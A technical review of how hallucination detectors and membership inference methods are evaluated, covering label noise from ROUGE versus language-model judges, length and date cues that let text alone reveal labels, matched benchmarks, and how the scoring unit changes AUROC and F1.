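Janiak and colleagues report larger drops in AUPRC and connect them with class imbalance. But new labels also change the share of answers counted as hallucinations, which is the expected AUPRC of a random detector. For Mistral's NQ-Open answers, that share is 92% by ROUGE and 61% by the judge, so the chance level falls by 0.31. EigenScore's AUPRC falls less, from 0.957 to 0.698.

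### Checking both rules against people

To find out which labels are better, Janiak and colleagues had three people assess 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The annotators agreed well with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's labels had a kappa of 0.72 with the annotators' consensus, while ROUGE's had only 0.14.

The paper describes ROUGE's errors inconsistently. The abstract gives it high recall and "extremely low precision", while the section on the human study gives it high precision and says that it misses many hallucinations. The results table supports the abstract, with a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957. The judge has the same recall and a precision of 0.736. These figures and both kappas fit the following counts:

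| | Flagged | Hallucinated and flagged | Correct but flagged | Hallucinated but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 167 | 67 | 100 | 3 |
| Judge | 91 | 67 | 24 | 3 |

ROUGE rarely missed a hallucination in this sample, but it flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers. The sample was not random, because according to an appendix, the authors deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Judging by the counts, the two must have agreed on at least 70 of the 200 answers, but a sample with so many disagreements still exaggerates the error rates of both rules. The study supports preferring the judge, but it doesn't measure how often either rule is wrong across NQ-Open.

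Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, using a random sample of 450 answers from another model, each labelled by four people. Language-model judges agreed best with the annotators, while most of the overlap rules used in earlier papers agreed poorly.

### How a shared length bias raises AUROC

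Wrong labels don't have to flatter a detector. If the errors are unrelated to its scores, they pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of "correct" labels that are right and b the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right. A derivation by Santilli and colleagues then simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) · (true AUROC − 0.5).

For Mistral on NQ-Open, ROUGE labels 92.2% of answers as hallucinated, while the judge labels 61.0%. Let a and b be the fractions of ROUGE's "hallucinated" and "correct" labels that are right. If the judge's labels are all correct, a + b − 1 is at most 0.66. EigenScore's AUROC would then fall from 0.669 with the judge's labels to at most about 0.61 with ROUGE's, provided ROUGE's errors were unrelated to EigenScore's scores. It is 0.873 instead, so the errors must be related to the scores.

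ROUGE penalises long answers, and several detectors give them higher hallucination scores, so labelling answers with ROUGE can inflate a detector's AUROC. For Mistral, the correlation with answer length is 0.89 for EigenScore and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Suppose a detector uses only length to score two short answers and two long ones, with one right and one wrong in each pair. With true labels, its AUROC is 0.5. If the overlap rule relabels the long correct answer as a hallucination, three answers are positive and the only negative is the short correct one. The detector ranks both long answers above it and ties on the short wrong one, so its AUROC rises to 2.5/3, or 0.83, although it has no information about correctness.

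High perplexity is supposed to signal a hallucination, but perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 may treat low perplexity as the signal instead. Mistral's perplexity is lower on longer answers (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE labels these answers as hallucinated. None of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full results is below 0.5, though 12 lie between 0.50 and 0.52, so the paper probably reports whichever direction scored better. If so, a user who treated high perplexity as a warning would get an AUROC of about 0.15 with ROUGE labels and 0.42 with the judge's labels.

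Santilli and colleagues found the same pattern across four datasets, four models and seven labelling rules. Length baselines were competitive under overlap-based labels but came last under judge labels. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers, which adds length but no information. Four repetitions raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

Some of the length signal is real, because wrong answers do tend to be longer. A detector can therefore benefit from length even when the labels contain no errors, which is a mild case of a benchmark's text revealing the label. With judge labels and example answers in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers has a mean AUROC of 0.713 over the three datasets, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama, length compares less well with the other detectors, at 0.721 against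 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for perplexity.

Researchers can test for this by comparing answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched hallucinated and clean answers by length, after which length alone had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53. Some detectors do no better than chance once length is controlled for. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), counting hedging words such as "maybe" gave an AUROC of 0.807 on mathematics problems, but only 0.474 after the effect of length was removed. Others keep most of their score. The detector introduced in *U-Space* (2026) lost 1.8 points under a length control, while the score from length alone fell from 68.6% to 52.4%.

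### Judges make mistakes too

A judge's labels also contain errors, mostly correct answers marked wrong. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It rejected 8.5% of the correct answers but accepted under 0.5% of the wrong ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge on legal questions wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%.

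Incomplete reference lists explain part of this strictness. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check answers against the facts instead of the reference list. On 624 answers, a judge that saw only the references rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 wrong ones. In most of the 66 cases, the list lacked a valid answer.

If errors of this size are unrelated to the detector's scores, they can't explain the drops above. With the GPT-5 mini error counts, a + b − 1 is 0.91, which would lower a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.77, a loss of 3 points, while Perplexity lost 27. Judge labels may well make detectors look slightly worse than they are, but the ROUGE-based scores for Mistral are still far too high.

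Labels from a language-model judge can inflate a detector's score when the detector resembles the judge. Chen and colleagues used a language model to label the answers in TRIVIA+, and 74.9% of its labels were accurate. A detector that prompts a language model for a verdict had an F1 of 0.929 on these labels and 0.692 on human ones. Flipping 15% of the human labels at random lowered its F1 to 0.613. The judge's errors therefore inflated the score, much as ROUGE's errors do for length-sensitive detectors. Perplexity, semantic entropy and EigenScore don't ask a model for a verdict, so they are less prone to this inflation, though they could still share subtler biases with a judge.

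"Judge labels" is also too vague a description to reproduce a score from. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced NQ-Open references with other names and asked judges to grade strictly by the new reference. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.6% to 64.2%, because its verdicts often followed what it had learned in training, while GPT-5 fell only from 98.4% to 95.7%. Two teams using different judges could therefore get different labels wherever a reference is outdated. The prompt also affects the labels, more for some judges than others. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4's labels under a prompt about faithfulness agreed only weakly with those of judges asked about factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7's labels under the same faithfulness prompt agreed much more closely.

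*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of correctness labels affects a detector's score. A detector's AUROC varied between single judges with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Perplexity ranked among the top three methods in 44% of cases under the labelling rule that most favoured it, compared with 12.5% under an average over judges.

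They recommend computing the AUROC separately for several judges and averaging the results, and found that using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging can't remove errors the judges share. Shared errors may be the majority; in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors on riddles. Finding shared errors requires a sample of human labels. This is feasible for short factual answers, on which annotators mostly agree, but harder for lies, where the labels are in dispute.

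## Benchmarks in which the text alone gives away the label

An AUROC can be misleading even when the benchmark's labels are correct. If the positives and negatives come from different sources, they may differ in length, vocabulary or date. A classifier can then predict the label from the text alone, without any information about the model under study. A detector that picks up the same differences scores well on the benchmark and worse on data without them. This problem affects benchmarks for hallucination detection and for membership inference, the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data.

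### Hallucination benchmarks with ready-made answers

Some hallucination benchmarks supply a correct and a false answer to each question instead of having the model under study generate one. The detector measures the model's activations or probabilities while the model processes one of the two answers, a setup researchers call teacher forcing. The answers come already labeled, but the correct and false ones may also differ in how they are written.

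In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well such differences predict whether an answer is correct. They computed six surface features of each answer: word count, average word length, vocabulary variety, hedging rate, number of negations, and whether it opens with a negation. They then trained a logistic regression, which adds up the features with learned weights, to predict correctness. Its input did not include the question, and they tested it on answers to questions held out from training.

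On the question-answering part of HaluEval, this classifier has an AUROC of 0.973. The correct answers average 2.3 words and the false ones 11.2, so length nearly determines the label. On MedHallu, which pairs conclusions about medical questions with false ones written by a language model, the AUROC is 0.821, and length alone gives 0.710. On TruthfulQA it is 0.715, mostly because of negation, and it falls to 0.641 without the negation count. The classifier scores close to chance on other benchmarks, such as BoolQ (reading comprehension, 0.525) and PIQA (physical common sense, 0.509).

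HaluEval supplies its own answers, so the length gap in them reflects how its creators built the benchmark more than how models make mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress*, however, treats the gap as further evidence that hallucinations tend to be long.

### Twenty-two detectors beside a text baseline

A May 2026 comparison tested how far such leaks explain detectors' scores. It covered 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six corpora, and ran every method on Llama 3.3 70B. It also included a baseline that measures text similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for similar texts. The baseline has no access to the studied model's internals, so its score comes from the text alone.

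The table compares it with the six surface features and two supervised probes. SAPLMA uses the activations of one layer, and DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, uses the activations of four layers and the differences between them.

| Corpus | Text similarity | Six surface features | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.97 (question answering) | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
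| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | – | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.97 (items from HaluEval) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | – | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The first column makes DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval less impressive. When the researchers had the model write its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62. They attribute the 0.34 drop to the leak, which probably explains most of it. But the new answers also needed new labels, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than false answers prepared for a benchmark.

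The researchers conclude that leaks explain much of the field's reported progress. Their HaluEval results support this for only some methods. Six of the 22 methods scored above 0.85, but 15 scored below 0.60, so the leak can't have inflated those scores. SAPLMA is among the 15, even though little more than counting words is enough to score 0.97 on the same data. Either these methods are insensitive to length, or the way the researchers ran them lowered their scores.

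RAGTruth's responses come from models answering freely, and 20 of the 21 methods tested there scored 0.57 or less. The comparison includes no text baseline for RAGTruth, but *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that response length alone reaches 0.664 on it, and the rule that flags every data-to-text response scores even higher. The near-chance results conflict with much higher published figures for probes on RAGTruth, so they don't establish that detection fails there.

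### When a high score counts as an artefact

The researchers flagged a detector's score as a possible artefact unless its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than the text baseline's. For scores above 0.85, they also resampled the test set to get a confidence interval and shuffled the labels to confirm that the AUROC then dropped to 0.50. Neither check can detect a leak, because resampling leaves the leak in place and shuffling removes it along with any real signal.

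The rule therefore depends entirely on the strength of the baseline, and a weak baseline lets artefacts through. On MedHallu, a method that needs the ready-made answers in order to run has a perfect AUROC of 1.00. The text baseline scores 0.71, so the method passes by a margin of 0.29. The researchers label it an artefact anyway, which is sensible but isn't what their rule implies. The surface features' 0.82 confirms that the similarity baseline missed part of the leak. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA beats the similarity baseline by 0.06 and passes, but it beats the surface features by only 0.04 and would fail. (The two studies used slightly different versions of TruthfulQA, so this comparison is rough.)

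The rule can also flag a sound detector. On HaluEval, where the baseline scores 0.98, a detector would need an AUROC of 1.03 to pass, so even a perfect one fails. In that case, the rule shows only that HaluEval scores can't be used to tell a good detector from a word counter. Equal AUROCs also don't prove that two classifiers use the same information, because they may rank different items correctly.

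A more direct test is to control for the cue, such as answer length in question answering. *Grounding Probes* controls for length when evaluating a probe that reads RAGTruth responses through a second model. The probe's AUROC is 0.894 overall and 0.881 among responses of similar length. Length therefore contributes little to the score, though the probe could still be using some other property of the text.

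Cues that are partly legitimate are harder to handle. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so a correct answer often has to deny something. A detector that relies on negation can therefore classify these answers correctly, but the same cue won't work for most statements. Namjoo and colleagues remove the question pairs that most strengthen the overall pattern, refitting the classifier after each removal, then restore any pairs that don't push the AUROC back above a chosen limit. This leaves 476 of 790 pairs and lowers the classifier's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528, but it can only remove cues that someone thought to measure.

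### Two probes on HaluBench

The best result in the May 2026 comparison was on HaluBench, where DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911. Both averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models. The researchers classify HaluBench as a set of freely generated answers, and they take the 0.14 margin over the text baseline as evidence that the probes detect a real signal inside the model.

Namjoo and colleagues found, however, that 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test items are copied word for word from the question-answering part of HaluEval, including the labels. At least two-thirds of the benchmark is therefore ready-made answers, and on that part the six surface features score 0.971 without using the question or the source. DRIFT's cross-corpus results are also consistent with the two benchmarks sharing a leak. Training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench gave 0.73, while no other pair of different corpora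 gave more than 0.61.

If the sample that the researchers drew from HaluBench had few HaluEval items, the 0.91 may be mostly genuine. SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is hard to reconcile with 0.91 on a benchmark made largely of the same items. But until someone reports the probes' AUROC separately for the remaining 4,900 items, the HaluBench result is weak evidence that the probes detect hallucinations. On TruthfulQA, they beat the surface features by only a few points.

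### How Min-K% scores a text

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data. The positives, called members, are the texts that were. People use it to look for copyrighted books in training sets, check whether a model has seen a benchmark's test questions, and audit attempts to make a model forget something. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced one widely used method, Min-K%, in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*.

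They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that a text seen in training contains fewer of them. Min-K% asks the model for the probability of each token given the tokens before it, keeps the k% with the lowest probabilities, and averages their logarithms:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) over the E least probable tokens.

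The original paper uses k = 20, so a ten-token text is scored on its two least probable tokens. If these have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score is −4.26. If they have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, the score is −2.65, so the detector ranks the second text as more likely to be a member.

Testing the method requires texts that the model has definitely not seen. Shi, Ajith and colleagues built the WikiMIA benchmark from Wikipedia pages about events. The members are 394 pages from before 2017, and the non-members are 394 pages created after the start of 2023, too late for the models tested to have trained on them. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72 on WikiMIA. On a similar test with books, using GPT-3, it scored 0.88.

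### Guessing the date

Every member is at least six years older than every non-member. A page about an event in 2023 contains many names and phrases to which an older model assigns low probability, whether or not the page was in its training data. Min-K% could therefore score well by measuring how recent a text is.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that never query the model. The simplest one looks for dates in the text and predicts "member" if the latest is before 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate on WikiMIA, it identified 52.3% of members, while the best published method, a refinement of Min-K%, identified 43.2%. A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts how often each word occurs, identified 94.7%.

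Methods that used only the text beat the best published result on all eight datasets examined, though sometimes narrowly. In one dataset of scientific papers, where the two classes were posted a month apart, picking out words typical of the earlier month caught 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best published method. Another dataset used old books from Project Gutenberg. Both classes had similar publication dates, but the site had changed the format of its prefaces between the two collections. Short strings from the opening of each book caught 55.1% of members, compared with 18.8% for the best published method.

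Min-K%'s score of 0.88 on the books test may partly reflect GPT-3's memorisation of famous books, but we can't tell how much from this benchmark. The bag-of-words classifier scored higher, at 0.914, though only 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test sets.

Date-split benchmarks are still used despite these findings. *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates a new method on WikiMIA, alongside a benchmark with a different design. A 2024 update of WikiMIA has the same fault. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a baseline that never queries the model, compared with 0.998 for the best published method. On a harder version, the published method scores 0.640 and the baseline 0.577, so the published method may be detecting something beyond the text features.

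### Splitting the data by training order

The cleanest remedy is to draw members and non-members at random from the same collection. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that have already been trained, using those whose developers published the training data, its order and copies of the model saved partway through training. For a given copy, the members are texts used in training before it was saved, and the non-members are texts used only afterwards. Because the order is random, both groups come from the same distribution.

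The experiment used copies of Pythia, a family of open models, saved near the end of the first pass through the training data. Text-only classifiers had AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected on a clean split. Min-K% scored between 0.489 and 0.502 on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and 0.504 on OLMo 7B, another open model. None of the methods tested on Pythia was significantly better than chance. With 1,000 texts per class, the standard error is about 0.013, so the experiment rules out a signal of the size reported on WikiMIA but not a very small one.

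An older approach takes a model's official held-out set and removes any text that also appears in the training data. Wang and colleagues explain why the remaining text can still give away the label. Suppose the developers removed duplicates only from the training data, and a rare document has two copies. If both copies land in the training set, one is deleted. If both land in the held-out set, both remain, because the filter compares held-out texts only with training texts. Duplicates are then more common among non-members, and a classifier can learn this. Wang and colleagues cite a bag-of-words AUROC of up to 0.86 on one such split.

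### Matching members to non-members

In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark by matching members to non-members. For nine kinds of data used to train OLMo 2, they collected non-members from the same sources and discarded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data. They then searched for a set of members with the same number of texts, nearly the same number of tokens and similar word frequencies, and matched dates and text quality where they could. Bag-of-words classifiers score between 0.48 and 0.52 on the resulting benchmark.

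Under these controls, the best of 15 methods that need no labelled examples averages an AUROC of 0.68. This method, one of the simplest, compares how improbable a text is under the model with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, can shrink it. Min-K% averages 0.66.

To measure the effect of matching, Shi, Xiang and colleagues also made a version with randomly drawn members for seven of the nine kinds of data, keeping the non-members and models the same. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC rose by 0.29 for perplexity and 0.23 for Min-K%, but fell by 0.31 for the zlib method. The largest change for any method was a rise of 0.42, also on these pages. Each method's AUROC changed significantly on three to six of the seven kinds of data, and most methods' AUROCs rose on some and fell on others. Readers therefore can't correct an AUROC from a mismatched benchmark by subtracting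 a standard amount, or even assume that it is too high. A mismatch may lower the AUROC of a method with a real signal enough to make it look useless.

Min-K% does better here than on CheckMIABench, even on data from the first stage of training, where it averages 0.56 on the 7B model. Differences in the models and texts may fully explain this, but the filter on shared sequences could also contribute. It removes non-members with common phrasing but does not remove such members, so the remaining non-members may be less predictable even to a model that has memorised nothing. A classifier that only counts single words would probably not detect this difference.

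### What still works under control

Some membership signals remain on OLMo-Detect, where the eight most effective methods average 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 0.90 on a version with worked solutions. On the largest models, the zlib method reaches 0.99 or 1.00 on GSM8K. For data outside the three curated mathematics sets, the same eight methods average 0.59. Repetition alone doesn't explain the difference, because posts from the question site Stack Exchange appear in the training data about as often as the GSM8K problems (six times), yet the methods average only 0.61 on them. These results are encouraging for someone checking whether a model has trained on a mathematics benchmark, but they offer little help to someone looking for a particular web page.

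Wang and colleagues also cite work in which much stronger attacks succeeded on pretraining data. They didn't have the resources to test these attacks, which require training many reference models.

Another option is to test whether a whole dataset was used in training, instead of a single text. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes this as a much easier statistical problem. Under the normal model introduced earlier, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between members and non-members, which is too small to judge one text by. With 1,000 texts on each side, the average scores differ by about four standard errors. Pooling also amplifies any difference in the text that gives away the label, so the comparison set still has to come from the same distribution as the dataset being tested.

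### Reporting a text-only baseline

An AUROC of 0.5 is the right baseline only when the text reveals nothing about the label. On HaluEval, a detector has to beat about 0.98, and on WikiMIA, a classifier that only counts words identifies nearly all members. A detector that scores 0.90 where text alone gives 0.55 uses information from the model, but one that scores 0.90 where text alone gives 0.95 may well fail when a user runs it on ordinary traffic. A reader can't tell these cases apart without the text-only baseline. It is also easy to compute, since classifiers like those above need only the benchmark's texts and labels.

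One baseline may not be enough, because a baseline at chance shows only that the features it used don't reveal the label. On the image benchmark LAION-MI, Emelyanov and colleagues used features of the images and caught 1.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, which is chance. Das and colleagues had caught 8.9% using the captions, because the non-members' captions were machine translations and lacked some characters that occur in the members' captions.

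The question's text, like the answer's, can give away the label. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) study probes that predict whether a model will be wrong before it answers. Models do better in some subjects than in others, and they can guess correctly on yes-or-no questions half the time, so a probe can succeed by recognising the subject or format of the question. Seo and colleagues estimate how much of a probe's performance comes from the question and subtract it to isolate the part that comes from the model's own state.

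A detector can fairly use the subject of the question to flag risky answers, just as it can use the task label on RAGTruth. But a paper that claims to have found an internal signal that the model lacks an answer has to show that its probe beats a classifier given only the question.

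## Scoring by token, span, sentence or whole response

RAGTruth's annotators marked individual hallucinated spans, but ReDeEP's AUROC of 0.73 is for whole responses. Other researchers use the same annotations to score each token. Both approaches produce an AUROC on RAGTruth, but the detector ranks responses in one and tokens in the other, and the share of positives differs.

### Units and conversions

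Some benchmarks also label entities, short stretches of text such as names or dates. A claim is a single checkable statement and may not match any one stretch of the text. Some papers call a whole response a passage.

Most benchmarks convert labels from a small unit to a larger one with an any-flag rule, which counts a response as hallucinated if any part of it is. Detectors' scores must be converted too, usually by taking the maximum or the mean. The maximum matches the any-flag rule, because it exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one part does. The mean can hide a single error. For example, if a ten-sentence response has one false sentence that scores 0.9 and nine true ones that score 0.1, its mean is 0.18, which ranks it below an error-free response whose sentences all score 0.2. The mean is better suited to estimating how much of a response is false.

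Converting from a large unit to a smaller one is harder. Belikova and Rykov point out that turning a verdict on a whole response into verdicts on its spans requires an extra step to locate the error. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) tests a token-level detector on HalluRAG, a dataset with sentence labels, by marking every token of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. If a single date is wrong in a twenty-token sentence, most of the tokens marked as hallucinated aren't part of the error.

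Scoring by claim also requires choosing how to split the text into claims. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia," in which the date is right and the place is wrong. The error makes the whole sentence false but only one of its two claims. If the splitter separated the day from the year, one of three claims would be false. Two teams can therefore get different claim-level scores from the same text and the same judgments about what is true.

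### How prevalence, F1 and AUROC move together

If each sentence is false with probability q, independently of the others, a response of n sentences contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When 10% of sentences are false, 65% of ten-sentence responses contain an error. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a detector that wrongly flags 5% of true sentences will flag 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of error-free twenty-sentence responses.

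The next table shows how one detector's results change from single sentences to ten-sentence responses. The detector catches 80% of false sentences and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, and 10% of sentences are false. The AUROCs assume the normal model introduced earlier, with a gap of 2.49 standard deviations. A response's score is the highest score among its sentences.

| | Sentence | Ten-sentence response |
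|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 65% |
| True-positive rate | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.89 |

F1 rises by 0.15 while AUROC falls by 0.07, although the detector makes the same decisions about sentences. The higher F1 is also less impressive, because flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.79.

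A team that wants to flag only 5% of error-free twenty-sentence responses has to lower the false-positive rate per sentence to 0.26%. Under the same model, the detector would then catch 38% of false sentences instead of 80%.

Length also becomes a cue, because longer responses more often contain an error and also get higher maximum scores. With five sentences, 41% of responses contain an error and the detector flags 23% of the error-free ones. With twenty sentences, the figures are 88% and 64%. A benchmark with mixed lengths can therefore reward a detector for tracking length alone, as ROUGE labels do for short answers.

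Real errors cluster within responses. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had people label the 1,908 sentences of 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. The annotators rated 40% of the sentences as entirely hallucinated. With about eight sentences per passage, we would expect fewer than one passage to consist only of such sentences if errors were independent, but 32 did. Because of this clustering, fewer responses contain an error than the formula predicts, and the bad responses contain more of them, which gives a maximum rule more chances to catch one.

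AUROC can also rise when the scoring unit is larger. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) notes that an annotator may mark "born in 2002" when only the final digits are wrong. Suppose each false span has five tokens, of which one scores above every true token and the other four score like true tokens. The token-level AUROC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.60. Scoring each response by its highest token score perfectly separates responses with a false span from those without one, so the response-level AUROC is 1.

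### The same detectors on tokens and responses

With real detectors, changing the scoring unit can raise or lower the AUROC. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports AUROCs for the same detectors on the same datasets, first by token and then by response, using the maximum token score. Because the metric stays the same, this comparison is the clearest evidence of the unit's effect. LettuceDetect and HDM-2-3B use only the text, LookbackLens uses attention patterns, and HallucinationProbes is a probe of the kind that Obeso and colleagues trained. RAGognizer is the paper's own detector, trained together with the language model.

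| AUROC, token → response | RAGTruth (question answering) | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.956 → 0.919 | 0.610 → 0.658 | 0.690 → 0.609 |
| HDM-2-3B | 0.906 → 0.880 | 0.687 → 0.754 | 0.750 → 0.696 |
| LookbackLens | 0.854 → 0.875 | 0.778 → 0.944 | – |
| HallucinationProbes | 0.701 → 0.781 | 0.700 → 0.833 | 0.764 → 0.763 |
| RAGognizer | 0.903 → 0.874 | 0.933 → 0.949 | 0.770 → 0.727 |

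The changes range from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.17. Every detector gains on RAGognize and none gains on HDM-Bench, so the direction depends heavily on the dataset. The top-ranked detector on HDM-Bench also changes, from RAGognizer when scoring by token to HallucinationProbes when scoring by response.

The training of HallucinationProbes may explain why it gains the most on RAGTruth. Obeso and colleagues train their probes partly on the highest-scoring token in each annotated span, so a probe can do well in training while giving low scores to the rest of a false span. Those low scores reduce a token-level AUROC but don't affect the maximum score.

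Even when a detector scores whole responses, its AUROC can depend on how word probabilities are combined into the response score. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) tests two methods on RAGTruth. One uses the confidence of the least confident short span, and the other averages confidence within each sentence and uses the lowest average. The span method has the higher AUROC on question answering (0.624 against 0.537), while the sentence method has the higher AUROC on summaries (0.540 against 0.503) and data-to-text (0.604 against 0.487). A team that knew only that the detector uses the lowest confidence might average by sentence when reproducing the span method. Its AUROC would then be about 0.09 lower on question answering and about 0.12 higher on data-to-text.

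### Two levels, with a metric that depends on prevalence

Other papers report two levels with metrics that respond to prevalence, or change the metric along with the unit. Three detectors illustrate this:

- CORTEX compares a language model's internal states with and without the source documents, and uses the highest token score as the answer's score.
- MIND, from *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (2024), is a classifier trained without human labels. Its developers cut off Wikipedia articles at an entity, have the model continue, and count a continuation without the right entity as a hallucination.
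- SelfCheckGPT samples twenty more passages on the same subject. Its best version asks a language model whether each sample supports a given sentence, and the sentence's score is the share of samples that don't.

| Detector | Metric | Smaller unit | Larger unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORTEX without smoothing (Qwen3 8B) | AUROC | 0.916 (token) | 0.901 (answer) |
| | Average precision | 0.534 (token) | 0.691 (answer) |
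| MIND (Llama-2 7B chat) | "AUC" | 0.676 (sentence) | 0.855 (passage) |
| | Correlation with labels | 0.494 (sentence) | 0.478 (passage) |
| SelfCheckGPT | AUPRC, then correlation | 0.934 (sentence) | 0.783 (passage) |

For CORTEX, the scoring unit explains both changes, but the change in average precision mostly reflects the higher prevalence of hallucinated answers. In the same comparison, average precision rises from 0.05 to 0.20 for a near-chance baseline that uses only how improbable the text is. The full version of CORTEX also smooths the scores of neighbouring tokens, with a different strength at each scoring level, so its two published AUROCs (0.937 and 0.908) come from slightly different detectors.

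The unit also affects which detector scores higher. With Llama 3.1 8B, CORTEX has a higher average precision than RAGLens on RAGTruth tokens (0.569 against 0.427), but RAGLens is ahead on whole answers (0.733 against 0.689). Furumai and colleagues suggest that judging an answer may require information about the whole text as well as its parts. RAGLens also has the advantage of training on answer labels, which CORTEX doesn't use.

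MIND's jump of 0.18 is probably a prevalence effect too. Its benchmark, HELM, has 3,582 sentences in 1,224 passages and labels the passages by the any-flag rule. The paper calls its metric only "AUC (Area Under the Curve)," but the values don't look like AUROCs. On text from the model OPT, the older detector SAPLMA has a correlation of −0.14 with the labels at both levels, which should put its AUROC below 0.5, yet its reported "AUC" is 0.62 for sentences and 0.75 for passages.

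The reported "AUC" would fit better as an area under the precision-recall curve, which for an uninformative detector is about the share of positives. On text from GPT-J, SAPLMA is almost uncorrelated with the sentence labels, and its "AUC" of 0.699 equals the share of the larger class (400 of 572 sentences). The paper lists those 400 as free of hallucination. If they were the positives, the any-flag rule would make positives rarer in passages and lower the area, but it rises to 0.83. The two column headings may therefore be swapped. Whatever the cause, MIND's correlation hardly changes between sentences and passages, so there is little sign that it works better on passages.

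SelfCheckGPT's sentence and passage figures can't be compared, because they use different units and different metrics. The sentence figure has a chance level of 0.73, since 73% of the sentences contain an error. With factual sentences as the positives, the same scores give an AUPRC of 0.671 against a chance level of 0.27. For passages, SelfCheckGPT averages the sentence scores and correlates them with the average human label, where an entirely false sentence counts as 1 and a partly false one as 0.5. This avoids a problem with the any-flag rule, which would leave almost no clean passages as negatives.

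Later papers had to use their own conversions. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) derives passage labels for the same dataset from the sentence labels and reports only accuracy on it. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores each fact separately and gives each sentence the highest score among its facts. Its sentence-level AUPRC of 0.925 is close to SelfCheckGPT's 0.934, so scoring smaller units didn't improve this result, though it does indicate which fact is suspect.

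Two versions of a detector can also use different units under the same name. The *OpenHalDet* version of MIND learns from labelled whole responses and uses the last token's internal state together with an average over all tokens. The original MIND learned from automatically labelled continuations and used only the last token's state. A difference between their scores is therefore weak evidence about whether the original results are reproducible.

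### Which tokens and entities count as negatives

Scoring small units also requires choosing which parts of the text count as negatives. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) computes token-level AUROC on incorrect answers only. This tests whether a detector can find the error in an answer already known to contain one. False alarms in correct answers don't affect the score, although a user would see them.

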